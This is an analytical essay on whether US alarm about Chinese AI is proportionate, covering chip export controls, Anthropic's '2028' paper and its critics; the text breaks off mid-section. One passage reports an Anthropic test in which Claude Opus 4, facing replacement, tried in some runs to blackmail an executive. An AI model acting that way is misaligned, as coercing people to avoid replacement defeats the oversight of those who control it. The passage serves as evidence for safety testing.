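# Is Western alarm about Chinese AI proportionate, and what does it cost in cooperation?

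## The AI rivalry between the United States and China, and what is in dispute

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2017, many American politicians, officials and company heads have described the two countries' AI industries as being in a race, and Chinese progress as a danger to the United States and its allies. Presidents of both parties have limited the computer chips that Chinese companies can buy. Critics, including China specialists and researchers on AI risk, argue that American leaders overstate the danger and that their alarm hinders cooperation on hazards both countries face, such as criminal misuse of AI or the loss of human control over advanced systems. Many people on both sides of this argument regard advanced AI as dangerous in itself, but they disagree about how much China adds to the danger.

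### The main terms

Most of the argument concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, uses the term in roughly this sense. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines the frontier by what models can do, without a fixed threshold of size or computing power, because the frontier moves as the technology improves. A Chinese developer can therefore surpass every model from a year ago and still be behind the current frontier.

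Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions differ. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any person. Since September 2026, however, the Trump administration has used "super intelligence" as its name for all AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*), so an American official who uses the term may mean an ordinary chatbot.

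Compute is the chips and computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models and competes with Chinese developers, describes compute as the most important ingredient of frontier AI in its policy paper *2028* (2026). The paper attributes most past gains in performance simply to using more of it. Companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands make the best chips and the machines that produce them. That concentration gives force to export controls, the US and allied rules that limit the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China, usually by requiring a licence that the government can refuse.

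Distillation is harder to stop at a border. It means training one model on the outputs of another so that it copies some of the other's abilities. A developer in China can send a large number of questions to an American model over the internet and train its own model on the answers. The technique is common in the industry, but American companies complain that Chinese competitors use it on their models without permission.

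An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify, because the developer has published its parameters, the numbers set during training. Several leading Chinese developers have released their models this way. This gives users everywhere a cheap tool they can adapt and lets researchers study how the models work internally. But as Anthropic points out, anyone who has the parameters can also remove the developer's safeguards.

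### From the 2017 plan to the 2026 summits

On 20 July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued a national plan for AI. According to the English text in DigiChina's *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’* (2017), China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The State Council wanted the core AI industry to reach 150 billion renminbi by 2020 and more than 1 trillion by 2030.

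Foreign readers could find grounds for worry in the plan. It called AI "a new focus of international competition", listed national defence among AI's uses, and said AI would help maintain "social stability" by tracking the public's moods and opinions. It also acknowledged that China trailed the developed countries in basic theory, core algorithms, high-end chips and talent, and called for attention to AI's safety risks. The plan alone is therefore weak evidence for either side, because it could be a bid for supremacy or an attempt to catch up by a government that thought it was behind. It is also nine years old, so it does not establish what the Chinese government wants from AI today.

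Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing an AI race to that plan. It is a history by critics of what they call the race narrative, in which US-China AI development is a contest that one side will win and the other lose. Company heads took up this narrative early. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told US senators that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. The following year Andrew Yang, a candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination, said in a televised debate that the country was "potentially losing the AI arms race". Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, objected that nobody had said what the race was towards. They argued that machine learning is a toolbox with uses ranging from recognising objects in pictures to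 composing music, and that it is unclear what it would mean for a country to win at that.

The alarm became official in 2021, in the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a bipartisan body of 15 technologists, security officials, executives and academics. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and its vice chair was Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, they described China as "an AI peer in many areas and an AI leader in some applications" and wrote that the United States "must win the AI competition". Their argument was partly about power, since rivals were building AI into their armed forces and a single plant, separated from China by 110 miles of water, made most of the world's most advanced chips. It was also about political values, since the Chinese state already used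 AI for surveillance and repression.

The same commission also wanted to keep talking to China, though this part of its advice gets less attention. *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, a chapter of the NSCAI report, warned that abruptly cutting research and business ties could hurt Americans, and proposed "targeted disentanglement" in sensitive sectors instead. It also recommended a regular high-level dialogue with China on emerging technologies, to find common projects and air grievances. The commissioners did the most to make the alarm official, and they evidently saw no contradiction between alarm and cooperation. If alarm has since crowded out cooperation, American worry alone does not explain why.

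On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration imposed the most important of the export controls. The rules restricted sales to China of advanced chips, parts for supercomputers and equipment for making advanced semiconductors. Officials would by default refuse licences to supply Chinese-owned factories producing chips above a set level of sophistication (for processors, a manufacturing generation of 16 or 14 nanometres or finer). Americans also needed a licence to help such factories. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), justified the rules by citing China's use of such chips for weapons, military planning and human rights abuses.

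In a briefing six days later, they gave a broader reason. As the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) noted, they tied the controls to a goal stated by Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, that the United States "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies. One can judge a rule meant to keep chips from the Chinese army by whether the army gets them, but a rule meant to preserve the largest possible lead has no obvious stopping point, and its value depends on what the lead is for.

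After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a set of linked beliefs spread among American policymakers. Transformer describes them as the beliefs that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. On those assumptions, a lead of even a few months could matter enormously.

In January 2025, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems in steps before it answers. By 27 January, the company's free assistant had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store. Carew, Cooper and Banerjee reported that investors, worried that cheap Chinese models would undercut the American leaders, sold technology shares around the world, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost $592.7 billion in market value in a day, a record for a Wall Street stock. A fall in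 share prices reflects investors' surprise and is weak evidence of how capable a model is. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen compared R1 to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that had shocked Americans in 1957 (Hetzner, 2025, *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is 'AI's Sputnik moment'*). David Sacks, then President Trump's chief adviser on AI, said R1 showed that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI, which Sacks believed had hobbled American companies.

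The Trump administration set out its own strategy in July 2025 in *America's AI Action Plan*, which opens with the sentence "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". The full text, in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), includes orders to enforce the chip controls more strictly and to counter Chinese influence in the international bodies that write rules for AI. It also assigns the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests AI models, to assess Chinese ones. The administration's policy on chips has been less uniform than its language. Some officials want to deny China chips, while Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. In November 2026, Chinese buyers could still obtain Nvidia's H200, its second-tier AI chip, under licence.

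Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping also returned to the subject of AI in 2026. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they agreed in Washington in September on a channel for handling AI-related incidents. They met again in Shenzhen in November. According to the US Treasury secretary in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), they agreed there that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. That same week, the US Commerce Department tightened the chip rules again.

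### Three claims in one complaint

Critics usually complain that exaggerated fear of China is preventing cooperation that would make everyone safer. This complaint contains three claims, each of which could be true or false regardless of the others: the fear is exaggerated, it is preventing cooperation, and that cooperation would make everyone safer.

1. American and allied leaders judge the threat from Chinese AI to be larger than the evidence warrants.
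2. Their alarm has reduced cooperation between the two countries.
3. The cooperation that was lost would have reduced the risks from AI.

Critics tend to make a stronger claim about cooperation, that a *misjudgment* of China has damaged it. That claim can be true only if the threat is overstated. It is better to ask first what the alarm has done, whether or not it is mistaken. If the fear of China is well founded but has ended useful talks, those talks were lost to a sound policy. One can still ask whether the loss was too great, but it did not come from misjudging China.

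Leaders could also have exaggerated the threat without much effect on cooperation, if talks would have stalled anyway over something else. The two governments have many other disputes. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that at Shenzhen Xi raised trade and Taiwan in the same conversation as AI. To show that alarm reduced cooperation, one has to establish what would have happened without it, which is harder than showing that alarm rose while contacts fell.

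Cooperation does not automatically reduce risk either. A joint declaration that neither government can check may change nothing, and some technical exchanges could give a rival useful knowledge. Others, such as a warning about an AI system that has escaped its operators' control, might be very valuable. The claim that cooperation would reduce risk is the least argued part of the complaint. Transformer, for example, cites scientists who want the two countries to identify and limit risks together, but does not work out which joint measures would have lowered which risk, or by how much.

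Some critics call the American attitude paranoia. Paranoia is fear without adequate grounds, so anyone who uses the word assumes that the threat is overstated, which is the first thing that needs to be proved. "Alarm" leaves the question open, because an alarm can be true or false.

### When alarm is proportionate

Whether alarm is proportionate depends on how likely the harm is, how large it would be, and whether the response reduces it. Likelihood and size have to be weighed together, because a small chance of a very great harm can justify strong measures. It is not enough for critics to show that the worst outcome is improbable, or for the alarmed to show that it would be terrible. "The Chinese threat" also covers several harms, including more efficient repression inside China, a shift in the military balance and attacks on foreign computer networks. Because these have different odds,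 each needs its own evidence.

Whether the alarm is proportionate depends partly on the effects of the response, which are easy to forget. In an invented example, a Chinese lead in AI has a 5% chance of ending in disaster for other countries, and a set of American measures lowers that to 3%. If the measures also end talks that would have cut the chance of an equally bad AI accident by three percentage points, they leave the world slightly worse off, even though the original fear was reasonable. If the talks would have cut that chance by only one point, the measures are worthwhile. No one knows the real values, and much of the dispute is about them. The same comparison can also show that governments have done too little.

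There are three recurring positions in the debate. Some, including Anthropic, think the alarm is justified. They argue that democracies must build and keep a clear lead because the Chinese Communist Party would use the most capable AI for repression and military power. Others think the threat is overstated. They argue that China's leaders want AI mainly for economic and social ends, and that believing in a race for decisive strategic advantage could bring one about. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in Transformer, calls this supposed race a "dangerous fiction". A third group, with Pascal and Hwang as early examples, regards China as a serious rival and wants the United States to compete and cooperate with it at the same time.

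These positions partly overlap. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, and is wary of calling the competition a "race" because the word suggests a finish line. Pascal and Hwang wanted the United States to stay ahead in military uses of AI. Much of their disagreement is about when to hold talks. Anthropic expects them to go best when the United States has a large lead, while Pascal and Hwang wanted them straight away to keep the rivalry stable.

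## The case that the alarm is justified

The fullest argument for the alarm is *2028*, the paper that Anthropic published on 14 May 2026. President Trump was visiting China at the time and Congress was debating chip controls, and The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* calls the timing no coincidence. Two Anthropic executives had already put much of the same case to Congress in 2025. Reduced to its premises, it goes roughly like this:

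1. AI will soon be powerful enough to shift the balance of power between states.
2. The Chinese Communist Party (CCP) would use that power for repression and military gain.
3. Chinese companies are the only close rivals of the American leaders.
4. Democracies must therefore hold a clear lead.

### Why a Chinese lead would be dangerous

Anthropic expects "transformative" AI, which it pictures as a "country of geniuses in a data center", by 2028. Jack Clark, the company's co-founder and head of policy, told a House committee that companies might be able to build such systems by late 2026 or early 2027 (Clark, 2025, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*).

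Anthropic gives two reasons why a lead in AI would matter to the balance of power. A state that controls a model with a new military skill, such as picking targets or coordinating drones, could deploy it in "weeks, not years". AI would also speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, so a country ahead in AI would pull ahead in those fields too. The paper's example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find weaknesses in software and combine them into an attack. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the CCP would have had first use of it.

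One argument for alarm is that AI could do much of the work of repression. Dictators have long been limited by their need for large numbers of people to watch and punish everyone else, because such people cost money and sometimes disobey. Anthropic cites Xinjiang, where the security agencies already use facial recognition and biometric records on a scale that human officers could not manage alone, and it expects frontier models to make such systems cheaper and more pervasive.

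Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025) that the CCP wants "run-the-table dominance" of the most important technologies, rather than coexistence or a division of labour with the United States. He said it wants China to be independent of foreign suppliers and the rest of the world to depend on China. As evidence, he cited an April 2025 speech in which Xi told the Politburo that China lacked key core technologies and must "face up to the gap". The speech shows that Xi wants to catch up, but it is much weaker evidence of a plan for dominance, since a government that merely disliked depending on a rival could say the same.

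The least controversial premise is that China is the only close rival. Chhabra credits China with a large pool of talent, a manufacturing base more than twice the size of America's, and more than ten times as much new generating capacity as the United States added in 2024. But it lacks advanced chips, so he calls access to chips, and to the tools for making them, the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

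The case for alarm does not depend on American AI being safe. Clark told the House committee that winning was "necessary but not sufficient", and described a test in which Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 played an assistant at an invented company. Emails suggested that an executive who was having an affair would soon replace the model. In some runs Claude tried to blackmail the executive, and models from every other major developer behaved similarly when tested. Clark concluded that "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China". American officials cannot inspect a Chinese laboratory, but Chinese officials can, and Clark did not argue that they would fail to do so.

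### Two scenarios and a target

In the scenario Anthropic hopes for, Congress and the administration close the gaps in the chip controls during 2026. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, and the lead is growing. Democracies use that lead to write the rules for frontier AI and repair their computer networks. Most of the world runs on American AI, and Chinese companies sell almost only to a few autocracies.

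In the other scenario, the gaps stay open, and Chinese developers keep training on smuggled chips, rented chips in foreign data centres and the outputs of American models. Their models are slightly weaker than American ones, but Chinese companies and the army adopt them faster, and Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap, adequate systems across poorer countries. Chinese military hackers get into more of the world's infrastructure.

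The paper's introduction warns that China might even overtake the United States. In the detailed version of the bad scenario, however, Chinese models are still "only a few months behind", and the paper put the actual gap in May 2026 at "at least several months". The gap between models in that scenario is therefore roughly the same as the present one. Anthropic is asking for a much larger lead than the United States has had recently, which is a more demanding goal than "staying ahead", the phrase the paper often uses.

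To reach it, Anthropic asks for three groups of measures:

- **Chips and tools:** tighter rules on chipmaking equipment, more money to catch smugglers, and an end to Chinese companies' use of controlled chips in foreign data centres.
- **Models:** a law stating that the distillation practised by Chinese laboratories is illegal, and help for American companies in sharing information about it with one another and with the government. The Decoder reports that Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.
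- **Exports:** government support for selling American chips and models to the rest of the world.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, objects in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that there are more than two possible futures. He thinks it is a big leap to conclude that repression would become entrenched around the world if China kept pace in AI. He compares the idea to the earlier American hope that the internet would spread democracy, which also overestimated a technology's power over politics.

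### Would a large lead make AI safer?

Anthropic also argues that a near-tie would be dangerous in itself. If Chinese models were level with American ones or just behind, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release products before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of losing ground.

The mechanism is plausible, but it applies to any close competitor, including a domestic one. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, several American companies share the frontier, and they would still be racing one another. A large national lead might, however, change the government's position. Congress can slow all the American companies at once, and the usual objection is that China would catch up. That objection would be much weaker with a two-year lead, but only if Congress were willing to give up some of the lead for safety. The paper does not say how much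 the country should give up.

Ding doubts that a large lead necessarily makes AI safer. He cites a theoretical model of AI races by Armstrong and colleagues. In that model, when teams know only their own progress, adding a competitor can raise or lower the danger, depending on the conditions.

Anthropic also claims that talks with Chinese experts on AI safety will be most productive when the United States is far ahead, because a leader has more influence over how others build AI and more to offer or withhold. It asserts this in a few sentences and gives no example of a technology where this happened. Ding points out that tighter chip controls will themselves damage cooperation, especially if governments later want to use features built into chips to check that both sides are keeping an agreement. Anthropic doesn't mention this drawback. Ding allows that the controls might still be worthwhile.

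The Chinese reaction suggests that the alarm does harm cooperation. In *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety*, published in the official *Science and Technology Daily*, Liang and Hu (2026) complained that Anthropic had recommended tougher measures instead of dialogue. The complaint is unfair, because Anthropic's paper endorses both. But if Chinese readers notice only the tougher measures, the endorsement of dialogue will not achieve much.

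### Deny China chips, or sell them?

People who think the United States must win the AI race disagree sharply about whether it should sell AI technology to China. Both camps want other countries to adopt the "American stack" of chips, data centres, models and applications. Chhabra makes an exception for China, arguing that "America should not power China's AI stack". He warned that selling China H200-class chips would come to look as foolish as admitting it to the World Trade Organization.

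David Sacks preferred Chinese AI to run on American chips, but he never proposed selling China everything. According to Lowe (2025), in *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*, he wanted in July 2025 to withhold the newest chips while taking customers from Huawei, the main Chinese chip designer. "I wouldn't give them the latest and greatest", he said in The Daily Wire's *Will President Trump Sell Advanced AI Chips to China*. He said Huawei would like Washington to ban all American chips in China so that it could have that market to itself and use it as a base to dominate the world market. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US*, which argues against the view of another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, quotes his measure of victory as "Winning the AI race = market share".

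Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made the same case to two House committees on 1 December 2026. "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G", he said, as quoted in EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). For Huang, the lesson of 5G mobile networks is that the United States lost by leaving the market to Huawei. Chhabra had drawn the opposite lesson a year earlier, that Western suppliers filled the gaps in China's technology until Chinese companies were strong enough to push them out.

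American chips sold in China today would mostly add to the country's supply rather than replace Chinese chips, because Huawei makes so few. Feith (2026), testifying to the Senate Banking Committee, cited an estimate that Huawei's output in 2026 would be 1 to 2% of American output. That favours denying China the chips in the short run. Over ten years, the effect of sales on Huawei might matter more, since they would leave it less revenue to improve its own chips. CSIS's *Export Controls* finds that the controls have already sped up China's drive for self-sufficiency. Anthropic replies that Beijing began spending heavily on chips years before the controls existed.

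The Trump administration tried limited sales, but the results are inconclusive. Trump approved exports of Nvidia's H200 chip in December 2025. Over the next six months, the Commerce Department licensed 879,000 advanced chips for Chinese customers, out of more than 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship (AsiaOne, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, 2026). Nearly a third of the licensed chips were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, all of which the Pentagon lists as linked to the Chinese military. But a Commerce official told Congress in July that there had been "very few" shipments, and Nvidia has since stopped sending H200s.

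Much of the resistance came from Beijing. In January 2026, according to CSIS, Chinese customs officials told agents that H200s were not permitted to enter, and the government told technology companies to halt their orders. This is a problem for Sacks and Huang's argument, because American companies cannot win the Chinese market if Beijing keeps them out. It fits Chhabra's view that the CCP will not accept dependence on the United States, but it also fits the view that American controls taught the CCP to avoid that dependence.

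By early December 2026 Congress was siding with those who wanted to deny China advanced chips. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that congressional leaders had agreed to add three bills to the annual defence bill, which was not yet law. The three bills would ban, for at least 18 months, sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, which is a generation ahead of the H200. They would also act against remote use of such chips abroad, require exporters to track advanced chips, and restrict chipmaking equipment from allied countries.

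### What allied governments have done

The allies' most important contribution is restricting exports of chipmaking machines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and export restrictions keep them out of China. According to Chhabra, the first Trump administration pressed the Netherlands for this restriction, and the Biden administration then worked with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan on wider limits. He regards such equipment as more durable leverage than finished chips, which buyers can stockpile or smuggle. He says the Biden administration's work with these governments was too slow and too limited to prevent stockpiling. He also wants the allies to tighten their controls to match American ones, so that Chinese factories lose access to allied tools, components and servicing.

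The allies have more to lose from these controls than American politicians do. Faisal notes that ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. One of the bills before Congress would give partner countries 150 days to align their rules with America's. The Dutch and Japanese controls came partly from American pressure, so they are poor evidence that those governments independently share the alarm.

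Limits on Chinese AI products have had narrower aims. In early 2025 Italy's data-protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, and Australia banned the company's products from government devices. A government can take such steps to protect personal data and official systems without believing that a Chinese lead in frontier AI would endanger the world.

### Who profits from each argument

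Anthropic and Nvidia would each gain from the policy they recommend. Anthropic's models compete with cheaper Chinese ones, and controls on chips and distillation would hold back the companies that make them. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned from China, wherever they operate. Chhabra said this put national security ahead of near-term profit, and Anthropic did give up customers. He also asked Congress to consider similar restrictions across the industry, which would stop Anthropic's American competitors from taking those customers.

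Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, has valued the Chinese AI market at $50 billion. Licensed H200s brought in less than 1% of the company's data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026, according to EconoTimes, so Nvidia's potential gains lie mostly in sales it cannot currently make. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) describes how Nvidia and its competitor AMD lobbied the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions of the defence bill. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of raising profits for years by "putting America's national security at risk" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

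An interested party can still be right, but its interests matter most when outsiders have to rely on its word. Two examples are Clark's estimate that DeepSeek was about six months behind, which came from Anthropic's own tests, and Huang's predictions about what Huawei would do with a protected market.

### Which premise carries the most weight

The case depends most on AI soon changing what states can do. If that takes a decade or more, a lead in AI models in 2028 is worth little, and the long-run harm from pushing China to build its own chip industry matters more. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* defends looser controls on this condition.

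In ChinAI, Ding argues for the slower timetable. He has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, and all of them took a long time to spread. Electricity took decades to transform armies, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. He expects AI to spread slowly for similar reasons. He cites an OpenAI experiment in which AI wrote all the code for a product, but three engineers had to reorganise their work around it and at one stage spent every Friday cleaning up. He also mocks Anthropic for always forecasting that transformative AI is two years away.

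The mockery is not quite fair, because a company that expected such AI in 2026 or 2027 can describe a world that has it in 2028 without contradicting itself. The history is a more serious objection, but none of the earlier technologies could help design its own successor. Ding accepts that this might make AI different but spends little time on the possibility, even though Anthropic's argument depends on it.

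Even if powerful AI comes soon, a short lead may not be worth much, and its value depends on the danger. For computer security, a few months can be valuable because defenders can find and fix weaknesses before an attacker has an equally good model. With Mythos Preview, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

A lead over China would do much less to limit repression inside the country, because the CCP gets comparable models a year or two later even in Anthropic's favourable scenario. A shortage of chips might still limit how many people it could watch with them, since running models takes computing power, as training them does. The fear of automated repression is therefore a better argument for withholding chips than for seeking a lead.

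The military value of a lead depends on how quickly armies adopt new models. If adoption takes weeks, an army with a six-month lead is the only one using the new models for most of that time. If it takes five years, the rival finishes only six months later, and could easily close that gap by being better at adoption. Chhabra himself warned that the United States could sprint ahead in building models and still "lose the marathon" by using them too little.

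Anthropic expects a short American lead to grow, because a company with more computing power can run more experiments, find better methods and use its best models to build the next ones. If so, a gap of months in 2026 could become a gap of years, which would be good reason to act at once. Otherwise, the United States would have to win its lead again with every new generation of models, and 2028 would be no more decisive than any other year.

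## The case that the threat is overstated

Critics of the alarm make several independent arguments. Some doubt that China is trying to win the contest American leaders describe. Others doubt that anyone could win it, fear that believing in the contest will create it, or distrust the people who talk about it most.

Western alarm about Chinese AI has drawn criticism almost from the start. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that a real race could lead developers to cut corners on safety or could lead to conflict, and that even talking about a race carried risks. They also wrote that such talk partly reflected real changes in strategy, including China's newly announced goals. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, now a professor at Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence, has since criticised the race talk more strongly.

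### Who is racing whom

Ó hÉigeartaigh's best-known argument that the threat is overstated is in the essay *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. In a passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he argues that the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important respects still is one. "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win", he writes, and he finds the stronger versions of the story almost only in the West. He thinks the real race to AGI is between companies based mostly in the United States.

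His thesis is narrower than its title suggests. In The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI strategy, accept that the two countries will be rivals in AI for now, but deny that China is racing to build AGI or superintelligence and turn it into lasting dominance. They point out that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubt AGI is close, and that the government has shown no sign of a crash programme to build it.

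Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, do not think a race to AGI is under way, though they say the rhetoric has moved in that direction. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China.

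Evidence that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are racing one another does not show that China isn't competing too. The historian Niall Ferguson sees two races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers (Ferguson, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*).

A country can also acquire dangerous AI without aiming for AGI. If a Chinese company matches each American advance to sell better programming tools, its models will get better at finding flaws in software, whatever Beijing intended. And Transformer notes that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all spoken of pursuing AGI, though their companies invest a fraction of what American companies do.

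Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is a good reply to the claim that Beijing plans to dominate the world through AGI, but a much weaker one to the fear of what the Chinese state could do with very capable models. It also bears on urgency, because a country can be more cautious if its rival is not racing to build AGI.

### Where the finish line is

America's AI Action Plan compares the AI race to the space race. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), replies that AI has no equivalent of the Moon landing. Armies will keep acquiring new AI capabilities, and each side will later have whatever the other has now. A lasting victory would require conquering the rival, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it into permanent submission. Arbel and Tokson think officials should tell the public if this is what they mean by winning.

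Arbel and Tokson also doubt that the race can produce a commercial winner. A social network becomes more useful as more people join it, which makes it hard to leave, but AI products show few such effects. Many users switch between models according to price, speed or style. Arbel and Tokson admit that there are strong arguments on both sides about whether a company could secure a lasting advantage. They also think an American lead is worth having, as it would be in any competitive industry. They complain that talk of a race stops governments from weighing costs against benefits for AI, as they do when regulating medicines or cars.

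A commentator for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, compares superintelligence to the atomic bomb, on which the United States could not keep its monopoly. The writer expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence, so the first country to get there would not be alone for long unless its advantage was decisive immediately.

The best reply is based on that exception. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes how, as Anthropic also expects, a small lead could grow once one side automates AI research. The leader could use its advantage to interfere with the other side's AI development, then build economic, industrial and eventually military superiority. Even without a finish line, the other side might reach a point where it could no longer catch up, which is just as bad for a government.

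Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns from AI self-improvement. They think chips, factories and electricity would also limit it, and that China would have an advantage in at least some of these areas. Unless self-improvement were exponential, they argue, a rival would soon catch up once its own systems began improving themselves.

However, the value of a lead depends on how fast AI is improving as well as on how long a rival takes to catch up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a follower is always six months behind. If AI capability, on some measure, doubles every year, the leader's systems are about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If it doubles every month, they are 64 times as capable, and the leader can do far more with the same six months. Whether AI research will accelerate anything like that much is an open question, and the strength of the finish-line argument depends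 on it.

The argument also changes when Arbel and Tokson turn to superintelligence. They object that deploying it before anyone knows how to control it would be extraordinarily reckless, which is a powerful reason not to hurry. But they also concede that there may be something to win, since its strategic advantages could be enormous.

In *The Race to What?* (2026), Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, responds to an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop developing AI while China continues, and that democracies need enough AI to deter attacks and defend themselves. But he objects to how vaguely people use the word "lead". One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals.

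Bauschard thinks the important gaps are those in particular abilities that change what one side can do to the other. His example is a Chinese system that could attack American weapons and infrastructure through computer networks when American systems could not detect the attacks, counter them or recover. He would consider that a serious danger whichever country had the best model overall. This is a better test than asking who is ahead, and some of the concerns behind the alarm could meet it. Anthropic's worry about Mythos Preview, for example, is about a specific ability to break into software.

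Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI could escape human control and then assuming that it would obey the Chinese government. This is a little unfair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei lists the risk that Chinese developers will fail to make their AI do what they intend, and presents military domination as the danger if they succeed.

### Could the alarm create the race?

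Even if China is not racing now, American behaviour might persuade it to start. Arbel and Tokson call the idea of a race a "hyperstition", a belief that becomes true because people act on it. American leaders who believe in a race spend more on AI and restrict chip sales. Chinese leaders take this as a sign of hostile intent and respond in kind, which the Americans then treat as proof that they were right. International relations scholars call this spiral a security dilemma, in which steps that one state regards as defensive look threatening to another and both end up less secure. Rendall and colleagues likewise think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence but may feel compelled to if the race narrative takes hold.

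The most serious version of this worry is about war. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which Washington takes increasingly aggressive measures and China, under pressure, looks for leverage, possibly around Taiwan. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics that Chinese leaders might act against Taiwan, or disrupt American AI development, if they thought American companies were close to AGI. Amodei regards an overwhelming lead as a safety margin, but China could see it as a sign that its time to act is running out.

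These are forecasts, and there is less evidence that the process is actually happening. Transformer reports that at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said the opening line of the AI Action Plan had made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This fits the theory, but it is only one remark. Phenomenal World (2025) judges that the Biden administration's chip controls were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. But more innovation by Chinese companies would not show that the government had been provoked into a race to superintelligence.

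American behaviour could influence whether China launches a crash programme for superintelligence. The usual reply is that China would compete whatever Americans said, and there is some evidence for this. In October 2018, four years before the main chip controls and before most American policymakers had thought about AGI, Xi told a Politburo study session that China must occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". Beijing clearly had its own reasons to want a strong AI industry, but wanting one is very different from launching such a programme.

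There is also some tension between this argument and Ó hÉigeartaigh's. If American companies are mainly racing one another, they will build enormous data centres and ever more capable models even without the narrative of a race with China, and Chinese leaders will see them do it. Dropping the word "race" from speeches might make Chinese advocates of caution more comfortable, but it would not stop this build-up, which is the thing most likely to frighten their government.

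The claim that American alarm causes the very race people fear is also hard to test. Critics can cite Chinese restraint as evidence that there was no race, and Chinese acceleration as evidence that the alarm started one. To test the claim, researchers would have to identify Chinese decisions that changed because of American alarm, but China's leadership publishes little about how it makes decisions.

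### Who benefits from the race narrative

Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer of an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". She is describing a common lobbying tactic.

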